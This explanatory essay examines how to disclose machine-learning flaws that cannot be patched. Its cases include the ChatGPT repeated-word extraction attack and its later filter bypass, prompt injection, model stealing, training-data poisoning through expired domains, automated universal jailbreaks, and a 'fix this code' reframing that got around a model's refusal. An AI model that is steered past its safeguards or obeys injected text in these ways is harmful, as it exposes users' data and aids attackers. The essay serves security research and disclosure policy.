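# Disclosing machine learning flaws that cannot be patched

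## Why does disclosure assume a fix, and why do machine learning flaws often lack one?

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could attack. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds one reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes the details after an agreed or fixed period. This period, called the disclosure window, is often 90 days by custom. The practice developed around ordinary software, where programmers correct mistakes in their code. Machine learning systems get their behavior from data, and their weaknesses are different. A researcher can make an image classifier misread a picture or get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards, and the company behind the system may have no fix to release when the window ends, or even years later. People who write about AI disclosure often prefer the wider word "flaw", which covers any unsafe or undesired behavior,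 including kinds that traditional security leaves out.

### How a report becomes a fix

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has relayed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) divides the work into phases. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it to the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the product), or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor is hard to reach or there are many vendors. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The parties publish an advisory, and the deployers, who run the product, install the remedy.

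"Patch" can mean a change that removes a vulnerability or, more narrowly, a change that blocks one exploit, which is a particular attack that uses the vulnerability. In ordinary software, one change often does both, because correcting the mistake also stops the attack. In machine learning, a change that blocks one exploit often leaves the vulnerability in place.

People delay disclosure because news of a problem helps attackers more than anyone else until a remedy exists. This reasoning assumes that a remedy will come. CERT/CC describes the participants as repeatedly asking what they should do with the information and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". It is unclear when that process would end for a flaw that nobody can fix.

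Besides buying time for a fix, disclosure also puts pressure on the vendor. Researchers at Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding unknown bugs in widely used software, had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then set a deadline and published when it expired. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without an available patch, so vendors met the deadline about 95.5 percent of the time. These are the team's own figures, and other things also sped up vendors in those years, but the contrast with the earlier decade is large.

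Disclosure also warns users, who can switch off a feature or stop using the product. In 2004 CERT/CC told people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one, which was controversial advice at the time. Publication also informs defenders. Project Zero releases technical details even after a fix is out, reasoning that attackers reconstruct them from the patch anyway, while most defenders don't have time to. The details also help with slower work on whole classes of bugs.

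Only the first of these purposes strictly requires a fix. Putting pressure on a vendor requires only that the vendor could do something. Warnings and shared knowledge can be useful even when no fix exists.

When a vendor cannot or will not fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the report with the label "WontFix". It defends publishing unfixed bugs on the grounds that, in ordinary software, a typical report describes only one link in a chain of bugs, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do, and a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. Neither reason applies well to a chatbot, where the written description of an attack may be all an attacker needs.

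### A shorter clock

The customary 90-day window is getting shorter. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish 90 days after a report whether or not a fix exists, with no extra month for users to install it. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Three days after that announcement, the AI company Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports it makes from 1 January 2027. These terms cover bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Reports that outsiders make to Anthropic fall under a separate policy, as Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains.

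The reason Anthropic gives is rediscovery. If one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so bugs that once stayed secret for months no longer do. Anthropic adds that models now help to write fixes, but fixes still seem to lag behind disclosures. As of 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed to 680 open-source projects, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Some of the others may be recent, or may have been fixed without Anthropic's knowledge.

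Both policies allow for hard cases. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule when a fix requires changing critical infrastructure or a technical standard. Project Zero will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that it kept private for 216 days. More significantly, Project Zero will no longer base the disclosure date on whether a flaw has been fixed. Silvanovich notes that vendors are trying remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program, and that agreeing on what counts as fixed had become unmanageable.

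So the disclosure window has always depended on both how long a fix takes and how long the flaw stays secret. If no fix is coming, only the second matters, and for software bugs that time is getting shorter. Neither policy gives figures on how often two people independently find the same way around a chatbot's safeguards.

### What an attack on a model looks like

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. For example, adding a faint noise pattern to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it. A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt a model into doing what the developer's safeguards exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider, who places text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model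 follows it as an instruction. The text might make an AI assistant send out the user's private files, for example.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the adversarial examples problem, which researchers have studied for over a decade. In each case the attacker looks for an input that makes the model err, and there are far too many possible inputs for the developer to check.

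According to *Securing AI*, a policy brief by Lohn and Hoffman (2022) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a programmer can usually fix a misbehaving program by finding the error and making a small, local change. A machine learning model's behavior comes from training on data, so there is rarely one faulty place to correct. The developer can retrain the model, but the brief gives examples of how difficult this can be. The winning entry in one competition to harden image classifiers against altered images needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. The same kind of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI left a known bug in its GPT-3 model because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Fixing one flaw can also create another. For example, a defense against images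 doctored to hide a tank may make it easier to doctor images so that a tank appears.

Lohn and Hoffman concluded that disclosures should prioritize mitigations over patches. Mitigations make an attack rarer, harder to carry out or less harmful without removing the vulnerability. They also expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, much as it does when a vendor stops supporting old software. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit the British health service hard because the service still ran Windows XP machines for which no patch was available.

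They listed two more differences. Many systems adapt to their user, so a weakness may exist in one person's copy but not in another's, and a single patch may not suit every copy. Machine learning exploits were also brittle in 2022 and seldom worked outside the laboratory, though events the next year showed that this no longer held.

Disclosure also usually starts with a report to the vendor, but a machine learning flaw may have no particular vendor. CERT/CC faced this problem when it issued a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The inventors of the method had no deployed product to fix. The companies that did have one were too many to list, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a product contains such a model.

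### The ChatGPT extraction case

On 11 July 2023, while working on something else, the researcher Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when prompted to repeat a word over and over. By 31 July he and his colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, had found that long stretches of the output matched a public dataset. ChatGPT was reproducing text from its training data. The team recovered several megabytes of it for about $200, including a real person's email address and phone number. With their strongest version of the attack, more than 5 percent of the output was copied verbatim in runs of 50 tokens (words or word fragments). They checked the output against roughly ten terabytes of text from the internet to make sure it was not plausible but newly generated prose.

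The disclosure followed the custom for software flaws exactly. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the open models in their study. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to refuse prompts that repeated a single token many times.

The team argued that OpenAI had patched the exploit without fixing the vulnerability, and explained the difference with a familiar database bug. Suppose a program pastes whatever a visitor types into its database commands. A visitor can then type a command that deletes a table. A firewall that drops any request containing that command will stop the attack, but the program will still run other commands that visitors type. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was the repetition prompt. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized a good deal of its training data and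 that certain inputs could make it revert from its trained chatbot behavior to plain text prediction. Existing tests had missed this almost entirely, because ChatGPT hardly ever emitted memorized text under them. The new prompt raised the rate about 150-fold.

The filter soon failed in the way this predicts. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood, two security engineers at Dropbox, found that OpenAI was looking for repeats of a single token, and that repeats of a short sequence of tokens still got through (*Bye Bye Bye*, 2024). These prompts extracted memorized text from GPT-3.5 and also from GPT-4, which the original study had not covered. The engineers reported the finding on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed it and asked for a 90-day window, and by 29 January the engineers saw that OpenAI was blocking repeated sequences too. They published with OpenAI's permission on 19 March, 55 days after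 the report.

Breitenbach and Wood describe the vulnerabilities as patched, which is true only in the narrow sense of the word, because a filter on prompts removes nothing from a model's parameters. A 90-day window was far longer than OpenAI needed to widen the filter, which took at most five days, but far too short to fix the memorization itself. Nasr, Carlini and their co-authors had found some memorization in every model they had studied, and no one could have promised OpenAI a comparable model without it by November.

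### Whether the newer defenses hold

All of that concerns models that developers replaced long ago, and defenses have multiplied since. The best test of these defenses is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

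The sample included different kinds of defenses. One model, trained by its developers to resist prompt injection, let through 2 percent of attacks from a standard fixed set and 96 percent of the adapted ones. Four of the defenses were safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Three of these failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the most resistant failed 71 percent of the time. In a competition with more than 500 people, participants got past the defense in every scenario Nasr and colleagues set.

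The paper is strong evidence that none of these 12 defenses is a fix, but much weaker evidence about how much good they do as mitigations. The attackers had ample computing power because the study tested whether each defense could be beaten at all, not how much effort that takes. A defense that loses to a well-funded expert may still stop a casual attacker, and Nasr and colleagues make this point about classifiers, which they call useful but limited.

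It also leaves open why defenses keep failing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a candidate explanation for prompt injection. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the web pages it has fetched and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers rely on them to determine whose instructions the model should follow. The study found that models infer a text's source largely from its style, and that the label has little effect when the two conflict. Text in the style of a user registered inside the models as user text at 76 to 88 percent even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. An attack that exploits the confusion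 succeeded about 60 percent of the time against six OpenAI models from 2025 that had almost perfect records against standard attacks.

If this is right, training a model to recognize known attacks makes it memorize exploits without fixing the vulnerability, so Ye and colleagues expect a "perpetual whack-a-mole". However, they measured the internal confusion in only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and left larger ones to later work. They report that the models they examined do not reliably separate trusted from untrusted text, and they list better training and design as an open question. The programmer Willison (2026), summarizing the paper on his weblog, went further and took it to confirm that models cannot separate the two.

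A defense that works most of the time offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini says that if a defense holds 70 percent of the time, an attacker can try four times and one attempt will probably work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. At 99 percent protection, an attacker needs 69 attempts for even odds, which a computer can make in minutes. This is why Willison said in May 2025 that in application security "99% is a failing grade". The real odds may be higher because attackers learn from their failures, or lower because a company can suspend an account that keeps trying.

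### What "unpatchable" covers

The word runs together three situations, and they differ in what a private report could accomplish.

Some flaws have no known fix. Adversarial examples against image classifiers are one case, and prompt injection appears to be another on present evidence, though no one has proved that a fix is impossible. Nasr and colleagues grant that one demanding form of training gives image models meaningful robustness, at least to the attacks used in the training. A weakness in a model also need not become a weakness in the product around it. Lohn and Hoffman suggest redundant sensors and tighter control over where inputs come from. Similarly, an agent with no means of sending files out cannot leak them, even if a malicious web page causes it to try.

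In other cases a mitigation exists, and someone has to decide whether it is worth the drawbacks. For GPT-3, the drawback was the cost of the repair. Stricter safety classifiers raise more false alarms. The defenses that Ye and colleagues criticize make a model treat legitimate requests as suspicious too, since a model trained to treat file uploads that way will do the same with an upload its user asked for. The security specialist Katie Moussouris made an argument of this type in June 2026 about a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code. As Willison quotes her, that capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". One can doubt whether such a capability is a flaw at all. But when a flaw is called "unpatchable" because the drawbacks of fixing it are judged too great, the vendor has made a choice,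 and a deadline or some publicity might still change it.

In other cases, a fix exists but cannot reach the systems that need it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can release a better version but cannot recall or update the copies already out there. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, and CERT/CC notes that some household devices need physical replacement before a flaw goes away. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, however, one change protects every customer at once, which is faster than most software vendors can manage.

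The repetition attack on ChatGPT fit more than one of these situations. Blocking it did not remove the memorized text from the model, but OpenAI could block it for all its customers within days because they reached the model only through OpenAI. Breitenbach and Wood warned that the attack also worked on many popular open-source models. Every organization running one of those would have to build its own filter, which would also leave the memorized text in place.

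## Without a fix, should a researcher warn, publish or hold back?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed how people might misuse AI and recommended that the field borrow from computer security where it could. They wanted researchers to explore practices such as the responsible disclosure of AI vulnerabilities, and suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. These recommendations left open who should be told about an AI flaw before the public, and how far in advance.

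Researchers who later found such flaws had to decide case by case. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the ChatGPT extraction attack, took part in three other disclosures. They are useful to compare because the recipients could do a lot about one flaw, less about another and very little about the third.

### Three disclosures

The most fixable of these flaws let outsiders steal part of a model. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next, and the model's last layer computes those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. So the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected enough scores through OpenAI's public interface to work out the length of that list, which OpenAI had kept secret. They then used the scores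 to reconstruct the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models.

OpenAI had agreed to the experiment, and the team deleted the data afterward. The team told every service it knew to be vulnerable, and several others where a variant might work. Carlini later said on the podcast Latent Space that the affected companies got 90 days. The attack used a feature that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Attacks were about ten times cheaper if the attacker could also see the resulting probabilities. OpenAI stopped offering the two together, which made its product a little less useful and annoyed some people. Google changed its interface too. At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models it had measured.

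Carlini said in the interview that this "was all patched". In the paper, he and his co-authors had made the more cautious claim that the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One version of their attack worked without probabilities but needed about 15 times as many queries. Removing the adjustment feature would have stopped every version they had found, but customers had legitimate uses for it.

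The team wrote that they published because the vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and because attackers were likely to find something so simple. Another group had found it at about the same time. The team also expected early documentation to help keep future systems secure.

Defenses against poisoned training data were weaker. Many image datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. But web domains expire, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets for $60. Earlier research had found that this share can be enough to plant targeted errors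 in a model.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. They also told Wikipedia about a related problem. Someone who knows when Wikipedia takes its regular snapshots can make a malicious edit just beforehand, and the snapshot preserves it even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended defense, a cryptographic fingerprint for each image that can be used to check whether the image has changed. The researchers also wrote the code for this check in the most popular download tool.

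Checking fingerprints also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of about 408 million images, Carlini and colleagues found that some 183 million had changed within nine months, and none of the changes they sampled looked malicious. Three large datasets released after the paper still had no fingerprints, so even publication did not reach everyone who needed to know. The team presented its work as answering a question that hundreds of earlier papers had skipped: whether anyone could get poisoned data into a training set.

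Nobody had a fix for the last of the three flaws. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini, showed that a computer could search for jailbreaks automatically. Their program looked for text that, when added to a forbidden request, made several small open-weight models likely to comply. The same text often worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the team had never seen. It succeeded up to 84 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent against Anthropic's Claude.

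The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They expected this to stop the examples in the paper from working, but they did not know how anyone could adequately address the underlying problem, "if at all". Three years later, Willison still wondered whether Anthropic had dealt with this class of attack, and thought its newer safety classifiers were relevant.

Zou and colleagues nevertheless thought it important to disclose the research "in full", because the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team could have found them. People were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, so the added harm seemed small for the time being, though they expected the risk to grow as models began to act autonomously. The disclosure was slightly less than full, since they left the complete attack strings out of the paper to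 limit harm. But they released the code that generates such strings, so the omission would only hinder people who could not run it.

### What publishing achieves

The claim that attackers will find a flaw anyway has uneven support. In the model-stealing case, another team did find it. For the automated jailbreaks, the claim was a prediction, and Zou and colleagues themselves asked why nobody had succeeded earlier with such a straightforward method. The expired-domain trick had been possible for years, but Carlini and his co-authors found no signs that anyone had used it when they searched two of the image datasets.

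An easy attack can go unused for a long time. This may only be because attackers had little to gain when few people depended on machine learning models. If so, the delay should be shorter now that more people do. AI models already speed up the rediscovery of software bugs, and they may do the same for weaknesses in other models.

A public warning is more useful when the people at risk can act on it. Someone who knows about prompt injection can disconnect an AI assistant from their email, and someone who trains models can avoid a dataset that has no fingerprints. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The victims of a resulting weapon or fraud may never have used the chatbot, and they can do almost nothing in response to a warning. The warning could still influence the companies and governments that decide where to deploy the model.

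Carlini argues for publishing attacks mostly because it helps defense. He told Latent Space that you don't know what is secure unless you know the best attacks, so the best known attack should be public. He would rather researchers exhaust the possible attacks than have someone find a very bad one, keep quiet for a couple of months and then try it on everything. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that papers are needed to show how easy attacks are, because the people who already know this won't write such papers. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) attributed his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic partly to a disagreement over publication. He believes that the science of machine learning flaws "should be open by default", but wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share this belief and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder.

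His position is less absolute than it may sound. In the Latent Space interview, he said he hoped that anyone who found a stronger version of the model-stealing attack would tell everyone how to patch the flaw, get it patched and then release the attack. A researcher cannot follow that sequence when there is no patch.

Carlini said, in a remark that Willison quoted in 2024, that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on fooling image classifiers, with very limited progress. That decade of open publication did not produce good defenses, but it did show that many proposed defenses fail, which is useful to anyone about to depend on one. He also described model stealing as one of the first attacks bad enough that a company gave up functionality in response.

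### What holding back achieves

A jailbreak may be a few paragraphs of text that anyone can copy. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, think this makes it dangerous to publish powerful jailbreaks openly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they warn that malicious users could extract dangerous information before the developer responds. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them with weapons and attack plans.

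They are also more optimistic about repairs than Zou and colleagues were. They think a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They reject Google's position that such problems need long-term work. If they are right, the ordinary reason for a disclosure window still applies to most jailbreaks, at least if "fix" means only blocking an exploit.

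This is less reassuring given research by one of them, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If a model has hundreds, blocking one or keeping it secret does little for safety. Secrecy matters more when a jailbreak is hard to find and gives an attacker help they could not easily get elsewhere.

A published jailbreak for an open-weight model adds little for an attacker who has the parameters and can retrain the model until its safeguards disappear. Carlini described on The Cognitive Revolution how he had helped students do this even to models designed to resist it. Secrecy is more useful when the attacker does not control the copy, as when a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model and an outsider attacks it by prompt injection. A published attack could then do lasting damage, because it will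 keep working on every copy already downloaded. Secrecy would give each company time to restrict what its own assistant can do.

### Announcing a flaw without its recipe

A researcher can also tell the public that a flaw exists, and roughly how serious it is, while giving the method only to those who might act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar approach, in which confidentiality agreements could cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer has a fix or a reasonable period has passed. Users and policymakers would learn that the safeguards had failed, but not how to repeat the attack.

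Warning people without publishing the method works only if the warning doesn't reveal it. An expert who hears that a certain feature leaks a model's parameters would know where to look, whereas an attacker learns very little from "we found a universal jailbreak." But the less a researcher reveals, the less others can check, and they cannot test defenses against an attack they have not seen. A trusted third party could confirm the claim, though for now people mostly have to take the researcher's or the developer's word for it.

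### How long to wait: an illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, a flaw causes 100 units of harm a month when every attacker knows about it and nobody takes precautions. If the researcher publishes, every attacker learns of the flaw, but users also hear the warning, and their precautions halve the harm to 50 units a month. If the researcher tells only the developer, 20 percent of attackers know of the flaw in the first month, and independent discovery adds 10 percentage points each month after that.

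| Month | Attackers who know the secret | Harm if kept secret | Harm if published at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 30% | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 40% | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 60% | 60 | 50 |

If a fix arrives at the end of month three, secrecy will have caused 90 units of harm by then, compared with 150 for immediate publication, so waiting is better. If no fix is coming, the two are equally harmful in month four, and secrecy is more harmful from month five.

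Under these assumptions, publishing on the first day is a mistake even without a fix. Waiting three or four months to publish saves 60 units, because few attackers know about the flaw at first.

In general, publishing is better than keeping a flaw secret once the share of attackers who know about it exceeds the share of harm that would remain after a warning. For a prompt injection flaw that users can avoid by switching off a feature, that point may come almost immediately. For a jailbreak where a warning prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 90 percent. The share of attackers who know would reach that level in month eight, and publishing would be better from month nine.

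The same arithmetic favors announcing the flaw without explaining how to exploit it. If users respond just as well and no extra attackers learn the method, harm in the first month is only 10 units. This kind of announcement causes less harm than silence unless it more than doubles the share of attackers who know the method.

The calculation's biggest omission is the pressure that publication puts on the developer. Publication may lead to an earlier fix, and a developer who expects the researcher to stay silent may never start on one. The calculation also leaves out what other researchers could build with the details, and it assumes that all users hear a warning at once and keep following it. Monthly averages are a poor guide when the worst outcome is a biological weapon, because a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh everything else in the table. When the numbers are uncertain, a researcher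 has reason to lean toward waiting, because they can still publish later but cannot take a publication back.

### Transluce's test for a feasible fix

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, turns some of these judgments into rules in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It sorts its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious users must also be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific technical fix must be feasible to implement. Transluce will generally report such flaws privately to the developer first and hold back publication for no more than 60 days. It allows longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort at a remedy. If the flaw may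 affect other systems, Transluce may tell their developers as well.

Behavioral flaws include most problems with what a model says and does, such as flattery, deception or bad responses to a user in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of these flaws. It considers whether a fix exists or the problem is scientifically unsolved, and whether the developer is likely to fix it in time. It also considers whether keeping the flaw private would protect the public, or whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products without helping attackers much.

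Universal jailbreaks are hard to classify under this scheme. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities because they are so severe, but its definition requires a feasible fix. If a universal jailbreak has none, a strict reading makes it a behavioral flaw, and the developer loses the general promise of advance notice for one of the most dangerous flaws an evaluator can find. Counting any filter that blocks the particular jailbreak as a fix could solve this problem, but nearly every jailbreak would then meet the definition, which would be little help in predicting whether the vulnerability will still exist after 60 days.

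In practice, the exceptions probably matter more for flaws that cannot be patched. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. The lack of a fix is a reason to keep a method of getting weapons instructions private, possibly for good, but with a chatbot that flatters its users, it is a reason to skip the private warning and tell the public.

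Transluce may also withhold some attack strings even from the developer, so it can later test whether a fix works on attacks the developer has not seen. Other exceptions cover personal information and evaluations under binding confidentiality agreements. It may also give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or that do not offer safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research.

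### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Individual jailbreakers have no such policy to follow. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of the best known, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, publicly claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and published what he described as the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples he had posted did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

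In July, however, he reportedly withheld the method for another jailbreak, which he called nearly impossible to patch, in part because he was worried about model bans. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government had recently shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity. A government that reacts this way takes the model away from everyone who uses it, a harm the calculation above does not include.

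If Pliny's description was accurate, waiting for a patch would have achieved little, and the value of his silence depended on how soon someone else would find the same method. Outsiders could not judge either point without seeing the jailbreak.

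## What happened when developers and governments received reports they could not fully fix?

Researchers who reported flaws that could not be fully fixed often found that the recipients had no procedure for handling them. CERT/CC's 2020 notice on classifiers trained by gradient descent (VU#425163) concerned no particular vendor, so CERT/CC could do little more than inform the public. Later reports concerned chatbots from identifiable companies, but those companies responded in very different ways.

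### Four reports about chatbots

In late 2023 Demeng Chen found a way to make ChatGPT discuss subjects in a picture that its restrictions should have blocked. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes advisories about them, sent the report to OpenAI. According to the Initiative's advisory, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), OpenAI replied that its bug bounty program, which pays for reports, did not cover this type of flaw, and that it would forward the report to the appropriate team. The Initiative took this as a rejection and published the case on 13 December as a "zero-day", a flaw with no patch. The advisory gives both 21 November and 5 December as the date of the original report, so OpenAI had either 22 days or 8 before publication. The only mitigation the Initiative could suggest was to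 restrict use of ChatGPT.

In 2025 CERT/CC reached many more companies but got few answers. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording across chatbots, Kuzsmar's (Inception) on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and Liddle's on seven. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave most of them 50 days but X only 17.

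The CERT Coordination Center's resulting notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025), says that various vendors sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But it prints only DeepSeek's statement and records receiving none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or X. DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability. The notice marks DeepSeek as not affected by the Inception jailbreak but also lists it among the affected services. Advisories about ordinary software usually tell readers which version contains the fix, but readers of this one could not tell which chatbots were still vulnerable.

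A researcher who writes to a company directly may get even less of a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, so developers do listen to its reports. But they dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

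A developer may also say it has fixed a jailbreak, which later turns out to still work. A researcher who worked with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked the reports "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher tried the Inception jailbreak again and found that the same prompts still worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, reports that the researcher complained in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Anthropic had not responded.

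If this one person's account is right, Anthropic was not even blocking the original exploit, let alone fixing the underlying vulnerability. Inception also has the same name as the jailbreak that CERT/CC had publicized about 19 months earlier. One possible explanation is that companies replace their models often, and a defense that stopped a prompt on one model may not work on the next. In that case, "resolved" would be true only of the model the company had tested.

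### How Amazon's findings reached the White House

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous of these abilities. Before the launch, testers inside and outside Anthropic, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

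Researchers at Amazon gave Fable open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it produced patches, and they manually turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explained that a model has to find a vulnerability to fix it, so an attacker could potentially use the same process to look for one. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. People quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) said such demonstrations were at the center of Amazon's concerns.

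Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a call with the White House. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, said that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

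It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before the government heard of it. Three days after the order, Kahn wrote that nobody had established when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, and Anthropic's later timeline does not give the date either. Anthropic seems to have had the paper before the order, because it asked Katie Moussouris to review it and she wrote that nobody had expected export controls. Kahn relates that an unnamed source even suggested to Axios that consulting her had helped provoke the controls. But a reporter quoted by Willison described what Moussouris received as the White House's report, so Anthropic may have gotten it from the government. If Amazon began testing only after the public release, Anthropic had at most three days to respond before the order, whoever heard first.

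### Ordinary defensive work or a known hole?

Moussouris helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and she said Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need a model that can fix a bug, explain the fix and write a test for it. In her view, the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defense.

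Moussouris had also dealt with export controls that interfered with disclosure. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and technology exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Fable and Mythos. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are weak evidence about the finding. They are better evidence that defenders rely on these models and that, as the signers argued, other available models have similar abilities.

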